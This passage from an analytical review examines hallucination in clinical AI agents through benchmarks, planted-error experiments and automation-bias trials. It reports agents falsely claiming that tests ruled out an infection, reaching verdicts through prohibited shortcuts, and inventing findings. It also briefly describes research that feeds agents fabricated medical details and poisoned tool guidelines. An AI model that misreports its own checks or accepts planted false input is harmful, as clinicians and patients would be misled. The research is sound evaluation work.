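GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, at 76.1%, followed by Claude Opus 5 at 75.6%. The lowest was 65.3%. In cases that called for one of the two indeterminate verdicts, systems wrongly gave a definite yes or no 21.3% to 55.3% of the time. When the record did settle the case, they wrongly called it indeterminate only 7.3% to 16.5% of the time.

Chatrath and colleagues conclude that every system abstains too little. The error rates support this, but the case counts make it less clear for Claude Opus 5. The published percentages fit a set of 150 indeterminate and 600 definite cases, which would mean that the model wrongly gave a definite verdict in 48 of the indeterminate cases and wrongly abstained in 63 of the definite ones. Its indeterminate verdicts would then be slightly more frequent than in the answer key, but often for the wrong patients. Telling it to abstain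 more would not fix this, because it needs to get better at recognising which evidence is missing.

#### An infection that nobody tested for

One case involved a patient with liver cirrhosis who had become confused, which happens when a failing liver lets toxins build up. These episodes usually have a trigger, and the agents had to determine whether the record established one. They found that the patient had stopped taking the drug that clears the toxins and had abnormal electrolytes and injured kidneys, all plausible triggers. But the patient also had fluid in the abdomen, which can become infected. Nobody had taken a sample of it, so the correct verdict was lack of data.

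Thirteen of the 16 systems gave a definite verdict, with stated confidence of 78% to 100%. Seven of them claimed that infection of the fluid had been ruled out. According to a company summary by Chatrath, Zhu and Xue (2026), they relied on blood cultures, urine cultures and a chest X-ray, none of which tests the fluid. GPT-5.6 Sol identified that the crucial test was missing but still answered no. The three systems with the correct verdict documented none of the required checks, and one of them stated 0% confidence.

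Some of these "wrong" verdicts are debatable. A doctor could reasonably say that stopping the drug was a trigger, whether or not there was also an infection. The agents received the question and the guidelines, but not the full rules for choosing a verdict, which were given to the models that helped write the answer key. Two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered yes to this case when they took the test. Part of what the benchmark counts as overcommitment may therefore be a failure to guess its rules. But the claim that an infection had been excluded is false under any reading of the question, and a doctor who believed it might not take the sample.

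#### Correct verdicts from prohibited shortcuts

Clinicians also wrote a list of required checks and prohibited shortcuts for each kind of question. For instance, an agent must not infer a diagnosis from a billing code alone or treat the time of an order as the time of the procedure. Chatrath and colleagues then recalculated accuracy, counting a correct verdict only if the agent had used no prohibited shortcut.

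Every system's score fell. GPT-5.5 dropped 4.8 percentage points to 71.3%, so about one in 16 of its correct verdicts involved a shortcut. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped 14.8 points, from 72.7% to 57.9%, so about one in five of its correct verdicts did. This is the "one in five" in the company's summary, and it is the worst of the 16 results. Claude Opus 5 was much nearer the best, at about one in 14.

An agent that takes a shortcut, such as relying on a billing code, is not always hallucinating. It may be right about the patient and may describe its source accurately. It makes a false statement if it presents the code as a confirmed diagnosis. In either case, the final verdict doesn't show that the same method could fail on the next patient.

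A separate check examined the claims in each report. Agents almost never cited a patient, admission or note number that they had not retrieved, and at least 98.5% of these identifiers were genuine for every system. This is much better than the 2025 agent that invented findings in nearly every simulated consultation, although the two studies counted different things. A language model then checked each clinical claim against the cited evidence and rated 96.4% of GPT-5.5's claims and 88.4% of Claude Opus 5's as supported.

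Most of the rest are claims the judge could not verify, some of which may be true. Across the groups of systems, there were three to five unverifiable claims for every contradicted one. If that ratio holds for the individual models, the evidence contradicted less than 1% of GPT-5.5's claims and 2% to 3% of Claude Opus 5's. If errors were independent, even a 2.5% rate would put at least one contradicted claim in about 40% of reports with 20 claims. The difference between the models may also reflect how much they wrote, since Claude Opus 5 covered more of the required findings.

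#### Who made the benchmark and the answer key

Most of the researchers work for Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluation services and so has an interest in showing that ordinary accuracy scores are not enough. Its summary advises healthcare organisations to test models on their own workflows. Co-authors from Stanford and other universities contributed to the benchmark, and the company has released code that outsiders can use to check it.

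The answer key is a bigger concern than the company's interest. Three AI systems, built on Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced it by majority vote. They all agreed on 556 cases and split two to one on 183. Clinicians decided only the 11 cases in which all three verdicts differed. In a sample, clinicians agreed with all 46 unanimous verdicts but with only 18 of 24 split ones. If one in four of all 183 split verdicts is wrong, as in the sample, the key has about 46 errors, or 6% of all cases. The clinicians also worked from the models' reports instead of searching the charts themselves, so they could have missed evidence absent from all three reports.

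GPT-5.5 helped write the answer key and judged the claims, and it also came first in the test. It led Claude Opus 5 by about four cases, so their order means very little. The more robust finding is that all 16 systems, including those from companies that had no part in writing the key, gave definite answers in many cases where the evidence was incomplete.

### What each way of scoring misses

The benchmarks differ as much in how they score an agent as in the tasks they set.

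| What the grader checks | Example | A hallucination it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Final answer | Reading tasks in MedAgentBench | An invented value that happens to be right |
| Final state of the record | Order checks in PhysicianBench | A false statement in a note beside a correct order |
| Step checkpoints | Reasoning and note checks in PhysicianBench | A false statement about something that no checkpoint covers |
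| Match to a reference trajectory | Tool choices in MedCTA | A misread result after the correct tool call |
| Prohibited shortcuts and cited claims | CliniCARE-Bench | A false premise that stays in the agent's working text, or a shortcut that nobody listed |
| Success on every try | Repeated runs in PhysicianBench | An invention that leaves the score unchanged each time |

Checking the final state of the record is the best way to find out whether an agent did what it claims. If the agent reports a referral that it never created, the grader will find no referral in the record. But the check can't show why the agent placed an order. If the agent guessed and the order happened to be correct, a grader could detect the guess only by comparing the order with the agent's earlier read requests.

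Reference trajectories have the opposite weakness. They can expose a skipped lookup even if the answer is right, but they also penalise an agent that reaches the answer by another sensible route. In MedCTA, no run by any model met the strictest standard for the whole trajectory, so that score can't distinguish a careless agent from one that took a different but sensible route. A list of prohibited shortcuts instead leaves the agent free to choose among acceptable routes.

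GPT-5.5 completed an average of 46.3% of PhysicianBench tasks per run, but only 28% in all three runs. If it had the same chance of success on every task and the runs were independent, it would have completed about 10% in all three ($0.463^3$). It therefore succeeds reliably on some tasks and rarely on others. A hospital that tried it once on each kind of task would overestimate how many it could handle consistently.

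Agreement between runs is weak evidence that an answer is correct. Chatrath and colleagues ran five systems three times on 148 cases. Each system gave the same wrong verdict all three times in between 13.5% and 20.9% of cases. These repeated errors made up about half to two thirds of all wrong verdicts. A hospital that ran the agent three times and accepted only unanimous answers would still let through most of the errors from some systems.

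Scoring the steps also introduces errors, because language models do much of the grading. In CliniCARE-Bench, a panel of five AI judges disagreed on 16% of the process criteria. The benchmark also splits very long trajectories into parts and records a prohibited shortcut if the judge finds one in any part. A judge may therefore flag a claim as unsupported because the supporting search is in another part, which would penalize systems that produce long transcripts.

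Ruhrberg Estévez and Kather (2026), in *How to benchmark medical AI agents*, argue that tests should assess reasoning, the safety of the process and the use of resources as well as the final output. None of these four benchmarks both checks every factual claim in the transcript against what the agent had retrieved by that point and records whether a later order depended on that claim. Doing both would be the most useful addition for measuring hallucination.

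### Exam scores and the newest models

The leading models all score close to 100% on exams such as MedQA, so these exams can't predict which of them will make the better agent. In September 2026, OpenEvidence's Darwin became the first model to score 100% on MedQA, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence’s new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*.

The available comparisons also suggest that high exam scores don't carry over to work with records. In a *Nature Medicine* study described in EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*, a Gemini model came first on US licensing exam questions with 97.4%. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 6% of the tasks on PhysicianBench. The two studies may have used different versions of Gemini, so the comparison is rough.

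The 6% is not a good measure of Gemini's medical ability either. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 72.7% on CliniCARE-Bench, within four points of the leader. In that test it ran in Google's own agent software and chose among four verdicts, while in PhysicianBench it ran in a minimal program written by the researchers and had to create orders and notes. When scores differ this much between two agent tests, an exam probably can't predict both.

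Even within a single benchmark, a system's overall score is a weak guide to how it will do on a particular kind of question. When Chatrath and colleagues compared pairs of systems on each kind of audit question, the system with the higher overall score did worse in 30.2% of comparisons. Fourteen of the 16 systems were best or tied for best on at least one kind of question. With only 30 cases per question, some of these reversals will be due to chance. Still, a hospital that wants an agent to audit kidney injuries would learn more from a test on kidney injuries than from the overall ranking.

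More computation did little to improve accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 produced 72% more text at its highest reasoning setting than at its lowest, but its accuracy rose only from 71.6% to 72.3%. This fits the liver case, where GPT-5.6 Sol identified the missing test but still gave a definite verdict.

Of these four benchmarks, CliniCARE-Bench (August 2026) has published scores for the newest models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. PhysicianBench's scores stop at GPT-5.5, so there is no comparable figure for how well later models place orders. PhysicianBench's developers are preparing a harder version in which agents use a realistic hospital interface with a mouse and keyboard. The environment for that version, HealthRex's *SimEHR*, includes a recording of Claude Opus 5.5 working through a demonstration task, but no benchmark results. The new interface will allow errors that direct data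 requests avoid, such as overlooking a result in another tab or leaving an order as an unsigned draft.

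## Experiments that plant an error or trace one to its source

When an agent invents a finding and then gets the diagnosis wrong, the invention may have caused the mistake, or the case may have been hard enough to lead to both errors. Counting errors can't separate these explanations. Suppose half of all cases are hard, and an agent invents a finding in 80% of the hard cases and 20% of the easy ones. Suppose also that it misdiagnoses 60% of hard cases and 20% of easy ones, whether or not it has invented a finding. Then 52% of the runs with an invented finding end in a wrong diagnosis, compared with 28% of the others, even though the inventions had no effect on the diagnosis.

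The bias could also work in the opposite direction and hide harm, because an agent that asks the patient more questions has more chances to make up an answer but also learns more. OpenManus was similarly accurate with and without unblocked inventions, but that doesn't prove the inventions were harmless.

Researchers can avoid both problems by planting the error themselves. They take the same case and the same transcript up to step $t$, insert a false statement in some runs but not in others, and let the agent continue. If $Y=1$ stands for a wrong outcome, the effect of the error is

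$$\Delta_t = P(Y=1 \mid \text{do(error at } t)) - P(Y=1 \mid \text{do(no error at } t))$$

where "do" means that the researchers set the content of the step instead of waiting for the agent to produce it. Hard cases are equally common in both groups, so they cancel out.

Researchers still have to count how often agents make such errors unprompted. If an agent invents a kidney value in 10% of runs, and planting one raises the share of wrong doses by 30 percentage points, inventions account for about three extra wrong doses per 100 runs. This estimate holds only if the planted error resembles the ones the agent makes itself.

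### A false detail in the prompt

The best-known planted-error study in medicine covers a single step. In *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable*, Omar, Sorin and colleagues (2025) gave six models 300 patient cases that each contained one fabricated detail. These details included a blood test called "serum neurostatin" and a "cardiac spiral sign" (HealthDay, *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info*). The researchers counted a reply as a hallucination if the model elaborated on the fabricated detail. In one reply, a model described the fictional "Helkand Disease" as a rare genetic disorder that causes diarrhoea.

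No real patient has a neurostatin level, so anything a model wrote about one must have been a response to the planted detail. Omar and colleagues found such elaborations in 50% to 82% of cases, depending on the model and the prompt. Medical Economics (2025) gives the top of the range as 83%, for runs without safeguards. A warning in the prompt lowered the average rate from 66% to 44%, and the rate for GPT-4o, the best of the six models, from 53% to 23%. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, made no significant difference.

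The group later repeated the test on GPT-5 (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025, *New Model, Old Risks?*). The model adopted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs without a warning, more than GPT-4o, but in only 7.67% with one. The drop suggests that GPT-5 can usually recognise a fabrication but often fails to challenge it unless warned. The warning may instead have made the model reject unfamiliar terms in general. Researchers could check this by adding real but obscure blood tests and seeing whether the model still accepts them when warned.

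A warning would probably help less with the errors that matter most in clinical agents. A model can notice that neurostatin doesn't exist, but an eGFR of 85 is a plausible result that only the patient's record can show to be wrong. The study also ended with the model's reply, so it measured whether a false detail survives one step but not whether it would have changed a treatment.

*Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation* describes a larger follow-up in which the same group tested 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs. Some runs used real hospital discharge notes with one false recommendation inserted, and others used social media discussions or simulated cases. Dennstädt writes in *Medical False Statements* that professional, clinical wording was especially likely to mislead the models. Eyal Klang, one of the senior researchers, warned in Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*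 that a model could repeat a fabricated recommendation from a discharge note as if it were standard care.

This matters for agents because they read discharge notes as tool results and write notes in the same professional style. A false statement in one agent's note would therefore be worded in a way the next model is likely to believe. Tools can also supply false information from outside the record. In *When Agentic LLMs Trust Poisoned Tools*, Gorenshtein, Omar and colleagues designed a test of this that gives clinical agents sham guidelines.

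### A hint in the middle of a consultation

When an error enters halfway through a consultation, the agent already has other information to weigh against it. Liu, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Examining the Vulnerability of Multi-Agent Medical Systems to Human Interventions*, using GPT-4.1 on 214 simulated cases based on MedQA exam questions. A doctor agent spoke with a patient agent for ten turns and could then consult a specialist agent for up to five more. The doctor agent had to state its best diagnosis so far after every turn.

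The researchers looked for "fault points", turns at which the diagnosis changed sharply. They converted each diagnosis into a vector that represents its meaning and compared it with the previous one. A turn counted as a fault point if the similarity was in the lowest 10%. Just before the doctor agent's turn, another copy of GPT-4.1 inserted a message recommending a branch of medicine and a type of disease. The recommendation was either right or wrong and came with or without reasons. The paper calls these messages "human interventions", although the model wrote them.

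The table gives the percentage of correct final diagnoses, with the results for hints that included reasons in brackets.

| Cases and timing of the hint | No hint | Right hint | Wrong hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cases, at the fault point | 50 | 56 (60) | 48 (48) |
| 25 cases, while talking to the patient | 60 | 60 (64) | 32 (32) |
| The same 25, while talking to the specialist | 60 | 60 (52) | 40 (48) |
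| The same 25, in both phases | 60 | 76 (60) | 40 (36) |
| 21 cases, when the diagnosis was far from the correct one | 19 | 33 (57) | 29 (29) |

In their abstract, the researchers report that correct hints improved accuracy by up to 40% and that wrong or biased ones reduced it by up to 6%. The 6% matches a separate test on the 50 cases, in which an overconfident wrong hint lowered accuracy from 50% to 44%. But in the group of 25, wrong hints given during the conversation with the patient lowered accuracy from 60% to 32%, or from 15 correct cases to eight. The abstract greatly understates the harm a wrong hint can do, although a difference of seven cases is too small to estimate that harm precisely.

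The 40% gain seems to come from the group of 21, where right hints with reasons raised the number of correct diagnoses from four to 12. This comparison is badly skewed because the researchers chose these cases for how far the doctor agent's diagnoses had been from the correct one in runs without hints, so almost any change was likely to help. Even wrong hints raised accuracy, from 19% to 29%. The model that wrote the hints also had access to the correct diagnosis, which a doctor supervising a real agent would not have.

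In two of the published conversations, the agent rejected wrong hints. In one, a patient taking the antipsychotic haloperidol was confused, feverish and stiff, and the hint suggested a viral brain infection. The doctor agent called this an important possibility but then returned to the correct diagnosis, a dangerous reaction to the drug. In the other, the patient had a rectal mass with bleeding, and the hint suggested diabetes. The agent received this hint three times and kept asking about the bowel. It could reject both hints because it had evidence against them, but it would have no evidence against an invented eGFR unless it looked up the real one.

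Wrong hints also led the doctor agent to request more tests, which supports the suggestion that inventions prompted OpenManus to gather more information. Here, though, the extra tests weren't enough to prevent the fall in accuracy. Right hints had a different drawback: they made the agent more likely to settle on a diagnosis early and skip the specialist.

To show that fault points are unusually vulnerable, the researchers would also have to insert the same hints at ordinary turns, because a wrong hint might do just as much damage anywhere in the conversation.

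The study also helps explain why GPT-4.1 scored 1.4% in the AgentClinic consultations, where it rarely gave a diagnosis. In this study, it had to name one after every turn, and it got 58% of the 214 cases right without hints.

### Faults edited into finished reasoning

*Constructing and Evaluating Clinical Reasoning Trajectories for Medical Agent* (Zhu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compared seven kinds of planted fault. Its framework, MedTraj, uses short written explanations instead of tool calls. Qwen3-32B answered medical questions, including some about the severity of elderly patients' illnesses, and gave its reasoning in numbered steps. The researchers then edited the explanations and had a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, score them again.

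| Planted fault | What the researchers changed | Effect on the quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant steps | Inserted steps from the answer to another question | Fell by 27% to 51%, together with replaced steps |
| Replaced steps | Substituted reasoning about another question | Fell by 27% to 51%, together with irrelevant steps |
| Swapped steps | Shuffled the order | No separate figure |
| Altered numbers | Multiplied values by 2 to 10 | Fell by 4% to 7%, together with removed steps |
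| Removed steps | Deleted critical steps, keeping at least half | Fell by 4% to 7%, together with altered numbers |
| Wrong, then correct | Put faulty steps before the correct ones | 0.540 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
| Correct, then wrong | Put faulty steps after the correct ones | 0.477 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning is more fragile to changes in its structure than to changes in individual facts. This holds for their score, but it would be dangerous to judge clinical risk that way. Ten times the intended dose of potassium can stop a patient's heart, whereas a paragraph about somebody else's illness will probably only confuse the doctor.

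The formula for the score explains much of the difference. It adds up marks for good qualities, with 30% of the weight on coherence and only 10% on whether the conclusion matches the reference answer. It then subtracts penalties, of which 60% depends on the share of claims that are hallucinated. The result $S$ becomes a value between 0 and 1:

$$V=\frac{1}{1+e^{-10S}}$$

Suppose a good explanation has a value of 0.999, which corresponds to an $S$ of about 0.69, and the planted fault turns one of its ten claims into a tenfold overdose. The hallucinated share rises from 0 to 0.1, so $S$ falls by $0.6\times0.1=0.06$. If nothing else changes, the value falls only to 0.998. The formula gives the overdose the same weight as any other false claim, and it compresses differences between good explanations. Some explanations may have contained no numbers to alter, which would make the average effect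 even smaller.

A clinical risk score would have to weigh errors by their consequences. Allaf and Ozcan (2026) take this approach in orthodontics in *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean*. They gave five models 100 questions, 45 of which named something that doesn't exist, and sorted the responses by clinical, operational and epistemic severity. They reason that a made-up citation and a made-up treatment protocol would lead a clinician to do different things.

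MedTraj also can't show how errors spread, because the model never continued from the edited text. The experiment shows that certain edits cause Qwen3-8B to give a lower score. This limitation is particularly important when comparing early and late errors. Errors at the end of an explanation lowered the score more than errors at the start, perhaps because the judge gave more weight to later text. In a working agent, an early error could do more damage, since every later step might build on it.

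Doctors' ratings only partly matched the automatic score. Three geriatricians each rated 300 explanations, and two of them gave ratings that correlated moderately with the score on most qualities. The correlations were lower for hallucination. In the published example, the doctors gave the explanation with the lowest automatic score a higher average rating than the one with the middle score.

#### The apparent collapse after step six

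Another MedTraj result seems to support the argument that errors compound. The average value stayed between 0.94 and 0.95 for the first four steps, dipped to 0.897 at step 5 and dropped to 0.649 beyond step 6. The hallucination ratio rose from 0.113 at step 4 to 0.392. Zhu and colleagues suggest four steps as a practical upper limit for medical reasoning.

But their prompt asked for two to five steps. Unless the model ignored this instruction or the software split up its steps, an explanation could only reach six or more steps through editing. Three kinds of planted fault add steps, either by inserting irrelevant ones or placing faulty ones before or after the correct reasoning. The researchers say their 87,000 explanations span all seven kinds of fault, so planted errors are probably much more common in the long ones.

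The results at step 6 fit this interpretation. The share of steps that clearly improved an explanation with a correct answer rose from 13.7% at step 5 to 30.7%, while the share that made an explanation worse rose from 18.0% to 26.6%. A mixture of edited explanations would produce both increases, because correct steps that follow faulty ones raise the score, while faulty steps that follow correct ones lower it. The collapse is therefore more likely an artefact of the editing than evidence that models reason badly after five steps. Repeating the analysis on unedited explanations would settle the question.

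### Passing a text from model to model

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when several models revise the same text. They ran 500 chains, half with two models and half with three. Each model received the original prompt and all earlier versions, then wrote its own version. The ten topics included vaccines, DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire.

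In the chains of three, the average hallucination score fell from 0.422 for the first version to 0.272 for the final one. This suggests that errors need not grow as they pass from one model to another. However, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Both measures could fall because the hallucination score depends partly on how closely each claim matches a list of reference facts, so a true claim that is missing from the list can worsen the score. The opening version's score of 42% therefore can't be read as the share of its claims that were false, since 79% of them were rated correct. A model that cuts unusual details will tend to improve its score, even if some of those details were true.

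Jamshidi and colleagues also followed individual claims from one version to the next.

| What happened to the claim | Share |
|---|---|
| Corrected | 35.2% |
| Kept as a hallucination | 21.3% |
| Weakened | 19.4% |
| Deleted | 11.4% |
| Amplified | 7.3% |
| Overcorrected, so that a true claim became distorted, unsupported or missing | 3.8% |
| Transformed into something else | 1.6% |

About a third of the claims were corrected at each handover, close to the illustrative recovery rate of 0.3 used earlier. But each handover in this study was a complete revision, while most of an agent's steps are small ones towards finishing the task. For example, an agent that has just recorded an eGFR will usually go on to the dose without revising the eGFR.

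The order of the models explains part of the improvement. The published averages imply that GPT-5.3 always wrote the opening version in the main runs. They also imply that LLaMA-3-70B, which had the lowest hallucination score of the three models, always wrote the last version in the chains of three. When the researchers changed the order in other runs so that GPT-5.3 came last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, compared with about 0.42 for the opening versions GPT-5.3 wrote. Revising earlier drafts therefore seems to account for around 0.09 of the 0.15 drop, and the choice of final model for the rest.

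The researchers also describe runs in which they insert false statements into early versions, and runs with longer chains of five and seven models, but they report no separate results for either. The published fall in hallucination therefore reflects errors the models made themselves, and it can't show how likely a planted error is to survive.

There is good reason to doubt that this result carries over to clinical agents. A model revising a text about photosynthesis can correct it from its own knowledge, because the facts appear in many textbooks. But no model has learned a particular patient's eGFR in training, so without access to the record, it could only remove the false value or make it sound more convincing. Removing it would improve the hallucination score but leave the doctor without a number needed to set the dose.

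The models in the study also produced only text, so no order could outlast the correction of the value behind it.

Looking facts up may be a better safeguard than repeated revision. In the same study, a single model that could retrieve documents had a hallucination score of 0.352 and an accuracy of 0.815, the highest of the methods compared. It removed fewer doubtful claims than the chain of three but kept more of the correct information. The equivalent for an agent would be to query the record again before acting.

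### Tracing a wrong answer back to one step

Researchers can also start with a failed run and work backwards. In *AgentHallu*, Liu and colleagues define the step responsible for a failure by imagining a correction. They take a trajectory $\tau$ with a wrong answer, replace step $t$ with a correct version and let the agent redo everything after it. If $\tau^{(t)}$ is the new trajectory, $y$ its answer and $y^{\text{gt}}$ the right answer, the set of hallucinated steps is

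$$\mathcal{H}(\tau)=\{\,t \mid y(\tau)\neq y^{\text{gt}} \ \text{and}\ y(\tau^{(t)})=y^{\text{gt}}\,\}$$

The responsible step is the earliest one in this set, $t^*=\min\mathcal{H}(\tau)$.

In the kidney example, suppose the agent makes up the eGFR at step 3, runs the dose calculator at step 5 and states the dose at step 6. Correcting any of these steps would produce the right dose, but only step 3 is the source of the error, which is why the definition specifies the earliest step.

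The definition works less well if the agent makes two independent mistakes. Suppose the agent invents the patient's weight at step 4 as well as the eGFR, and either false value is enough to make the dose wrong. Correcting only one of them still leaves the dose wrong. The earliest single correction that works is at step 5, where the agent could give the calculator the right values. Under the definition, the source of the error would therefore be the calculator call rather than either invented value.

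Rerunning trajectories this way would support causal claims for the same reason that planting errors does, but the paper describes no such reruns. Instead, ten graduate-level annotators with AI expertise used model-written solutions to help them judge which step was responsible. Before discussing their disagreements, they agreed on the step in 77.9% of cases. The labels are therefore informed opinions about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

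The benchmark contains 693 trajectories, of which 443 end in a wrong answer. They average 7.6 steps and cover general knowledge, science, mathematics, everyday assistance and tool use, but not medicine. Liu and colleagues asked 13 models, all from 2025 or earlier, to find the step that caused the wrong answer. The table shows how often three of these models found the correct step, as a percentage, compared with random guessing.

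| Model | All errors | Reasoning errors | Tool-use errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 41.1 | 64.4 | 14.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33.4 | 44.9 | 19.4 |
| GPT-5 | 32.7 | 57.6 | 4.9 |
| Random guessing | 8.7 | 10.3 | 7.2 |

The five proprietary models averaged 11.6% on tool-use errors, which include skipped calls and wrong arguments. GPT-5 did worse than chance. In a clinical agent, a skipped eGFR request would be a tool-use error. It may be hard to spot because the transcript would show a normal-looking value and no false tool result, so the only sign of the error would be the missing call.

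GPT-5's overall accuracy fell from 40.3% in trajectories of up to five steps to 23.9% in those with at least 11. Some of this decline is expected, since a longer trajectory has more steps that could be chosen wrongly. A hospital investigating a bad order from an agent that took 27 steps would have to search a transcript in the length range where GPT-5's accuracy was lowest.

Models did better when they read the trajectory one step at a time and stopped at the first hallucination they found. GPT-5 located 42.7% of the responsible steps this way, but used more than three times as much text. The figures may underestimate how well models would do on ordinary failures, because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory on which four judge models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed.

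The set $\mathcal{H}(\tau)$ is empty whenever the final answer is right, so the definition misses anything the agent made up along the way. The original version of OpenManus diagnosed 48.1% of the 214 MedQA cases correctly, or about 103, but it made something up in all but six of the consultations. At least 97 of its correct diagnoses therefore came from consultations containing inventions that the definition would miss.

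## Whether clinicians and automatic checks catch the error

If a doctor must approve an agent's orders, as effectively happens with a chat model's advice, the main difference between the agent and the chat model may disappear, depending on how often the doctor notices errors. If a system makes a dangerous false statement in a share $h$ of tasks, and its reader misses a share $m$ of those statements, an error gets through in a share $h \times m$ of tasks. If an agent's reviewers miss errors at four times the rate of a chat model's readers, the agent has to make errors at a quarter of the chat model's rate to be equally safe.

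Most experiments on $m$ have used drafts and diagnostic suggestions, which are closer to chat answers than to a queue of orders from an agent.

### Errors that survive editing

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) describes a randomised trial in a paediatric emergency department. An open model running on the hospital's own computers drafted discharge documents for 58 children, while staff assembled documents for another 59 from templates. Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They missed 4 of the 22 statements that had no support in the chart (18%) and 16 of the 22 abbreviations that the model had expanded wrongly (73%).

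A doctor who has just treated a child knows what happened in the room, so an added claim stands out. A wrongly expanded abbreviation is harder to notice because it replaces something that is in the chart and reads naturally. An invented eGFR of 85 would probably be hard to notice too, since a doctor expects an eGFR in the note and 85 is an ordinary value. These results come from few cases, though, so the true miss rate for abbreviations could be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

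The trial's assessors found no discrepancy in the final records that they considered seriously consequential. This is reassuring for discharge papers, but the trial had only 58 AI drafts, so the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 5%.

A draft that clinicians edit less can still contain more errors. Small, Austrian and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model*, had residents edit summaries of 100 hospital stays without knowing whether a model or a physician had written them. The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians'. Yet Subramanian and Rosner (2025), in *Advancing Toward Clinical Deployment of AI-Generated Discharge Summaries*, point out that even after editing, the model's summaries contained more invented content than the physicians'. They suspect this was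 partly because the ten residents had 10 minutes to read the record of a patient they had never met and 3 minutes to edit the summary.

Experience may help clinicians catch errors. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 drafts found one fabrication, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six physicians deleted it, and the least experienced left it in. One error can't establish a pattern, but the radiology results below also suggest that experience helps.

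Doctors also heavily edit the AI drafts they use to answer patients' messages. Mass General Brigham's *Pitfalls and Opportunities for Generative AI in Patient Messaging Systems* reported in 2024 that 7% of drafted replies would have been unsafe to send unedited. According to *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, clinicians in real pilots seldom used the drafts, changed nearly all of those they did use, and did not consistently save time. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which covers a study of 146,000 conversations between patients and primary care physicians, also warns that mistakes can take up doctors' time. Doctors may edit heavily because they check carefully, or only because they dislike the style, so to find $m$, researchers have to compare the unedited draft with the final message and count the errors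 that remain.

### When the advice is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other information contradicts it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* tested for it in mid-2025 in 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using language models and criticising their output. They diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's suggestions. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors in three of the six suggestions.

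The physicians with flawed advice put the correct diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. The adjusted difference was 18.3 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained an error, the difference in those cases was probably closer to 37 points. Every physician had access to AI advice, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice is worse than no advice.

In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026), thirteen family physicians in Spain held 260 voice consultations with simulated patients. In some consultations, an assistant built on GPT-4o displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. In the others, it generated them but the physician never saw them. When the assistant was wrong, the physician's first diagnosis matched its suggestion 55.8% of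 the time if the suggestion was visible and 38.8% if it was hidden.

This difference was not statistically significant, but physicians who had not seen the assistant's wrong diagnosis still reached it 38.8% of the time. Some cases mislead both doctors and models, so a doctor's approval is not a fully independent check.

The assistant still helped overall. Physicians included the correct diagnosis among their top three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% of those without it, although consultations with it took 10.7% longer. The comparison somewhat overstates the assistant's benefit, because the unassisted physicians were not allowed to look anything up. The paper's listed affiliations include the assistant's manufacturer.

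The largest effect comes from a mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026). Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows the percentage of images the radiologists rated correctly.

| Radiologists | Usual accuracy | With a wrong suggestion |
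|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7 | 19.8 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3 | 24.8 |
| Very experienced | 82.3 | 45.5 |

A short run of good advice led even very experienced readers to follow bad advice about half the time. An agent that gets 95% of its orders right has a 60% chance of getting the first ten right, so most reviewers would develop the same trust. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, also found that further training in radiology strongly protected against automation bias. Clinical experience seems to protect more than a course on AI, though neither removes the problem.

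*ER Doctors Would Act on Fake AI Abstracts* (Yesil, 2026) reports on a trial in which well-structured but fabricated research abstracts persuaded acute care physicians. A reviewer who has to judge an agent's order by the study it cites may be misled in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that physicians in real clinics are less easily influenced. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* looked for signs of copying in a randomised trial with real patients. If physicians had adopted the chatbot's content, their notes should have differed from those of physicians who worked without it. A classifier could barely tell the two groups' notes apart, and there were no significant differences in diagnoses, test orders or treatment plans. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a few false values across many notes would hardly affect such an analysis, so $m$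 could still be high.

Doctors can also err by rejecting correct advice. An August 2026 article in Medical Economics describes "algorithm aversion", the tendency to override a machine's advice even after learning that it is more accurate. About three quarters of studies on the subject have found it, and it is strongest among highly trained experts. A reviewer who cancels correct orders delays treatment, so a low $m$ alone does not make approval worthwhile.

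### Where to put the check

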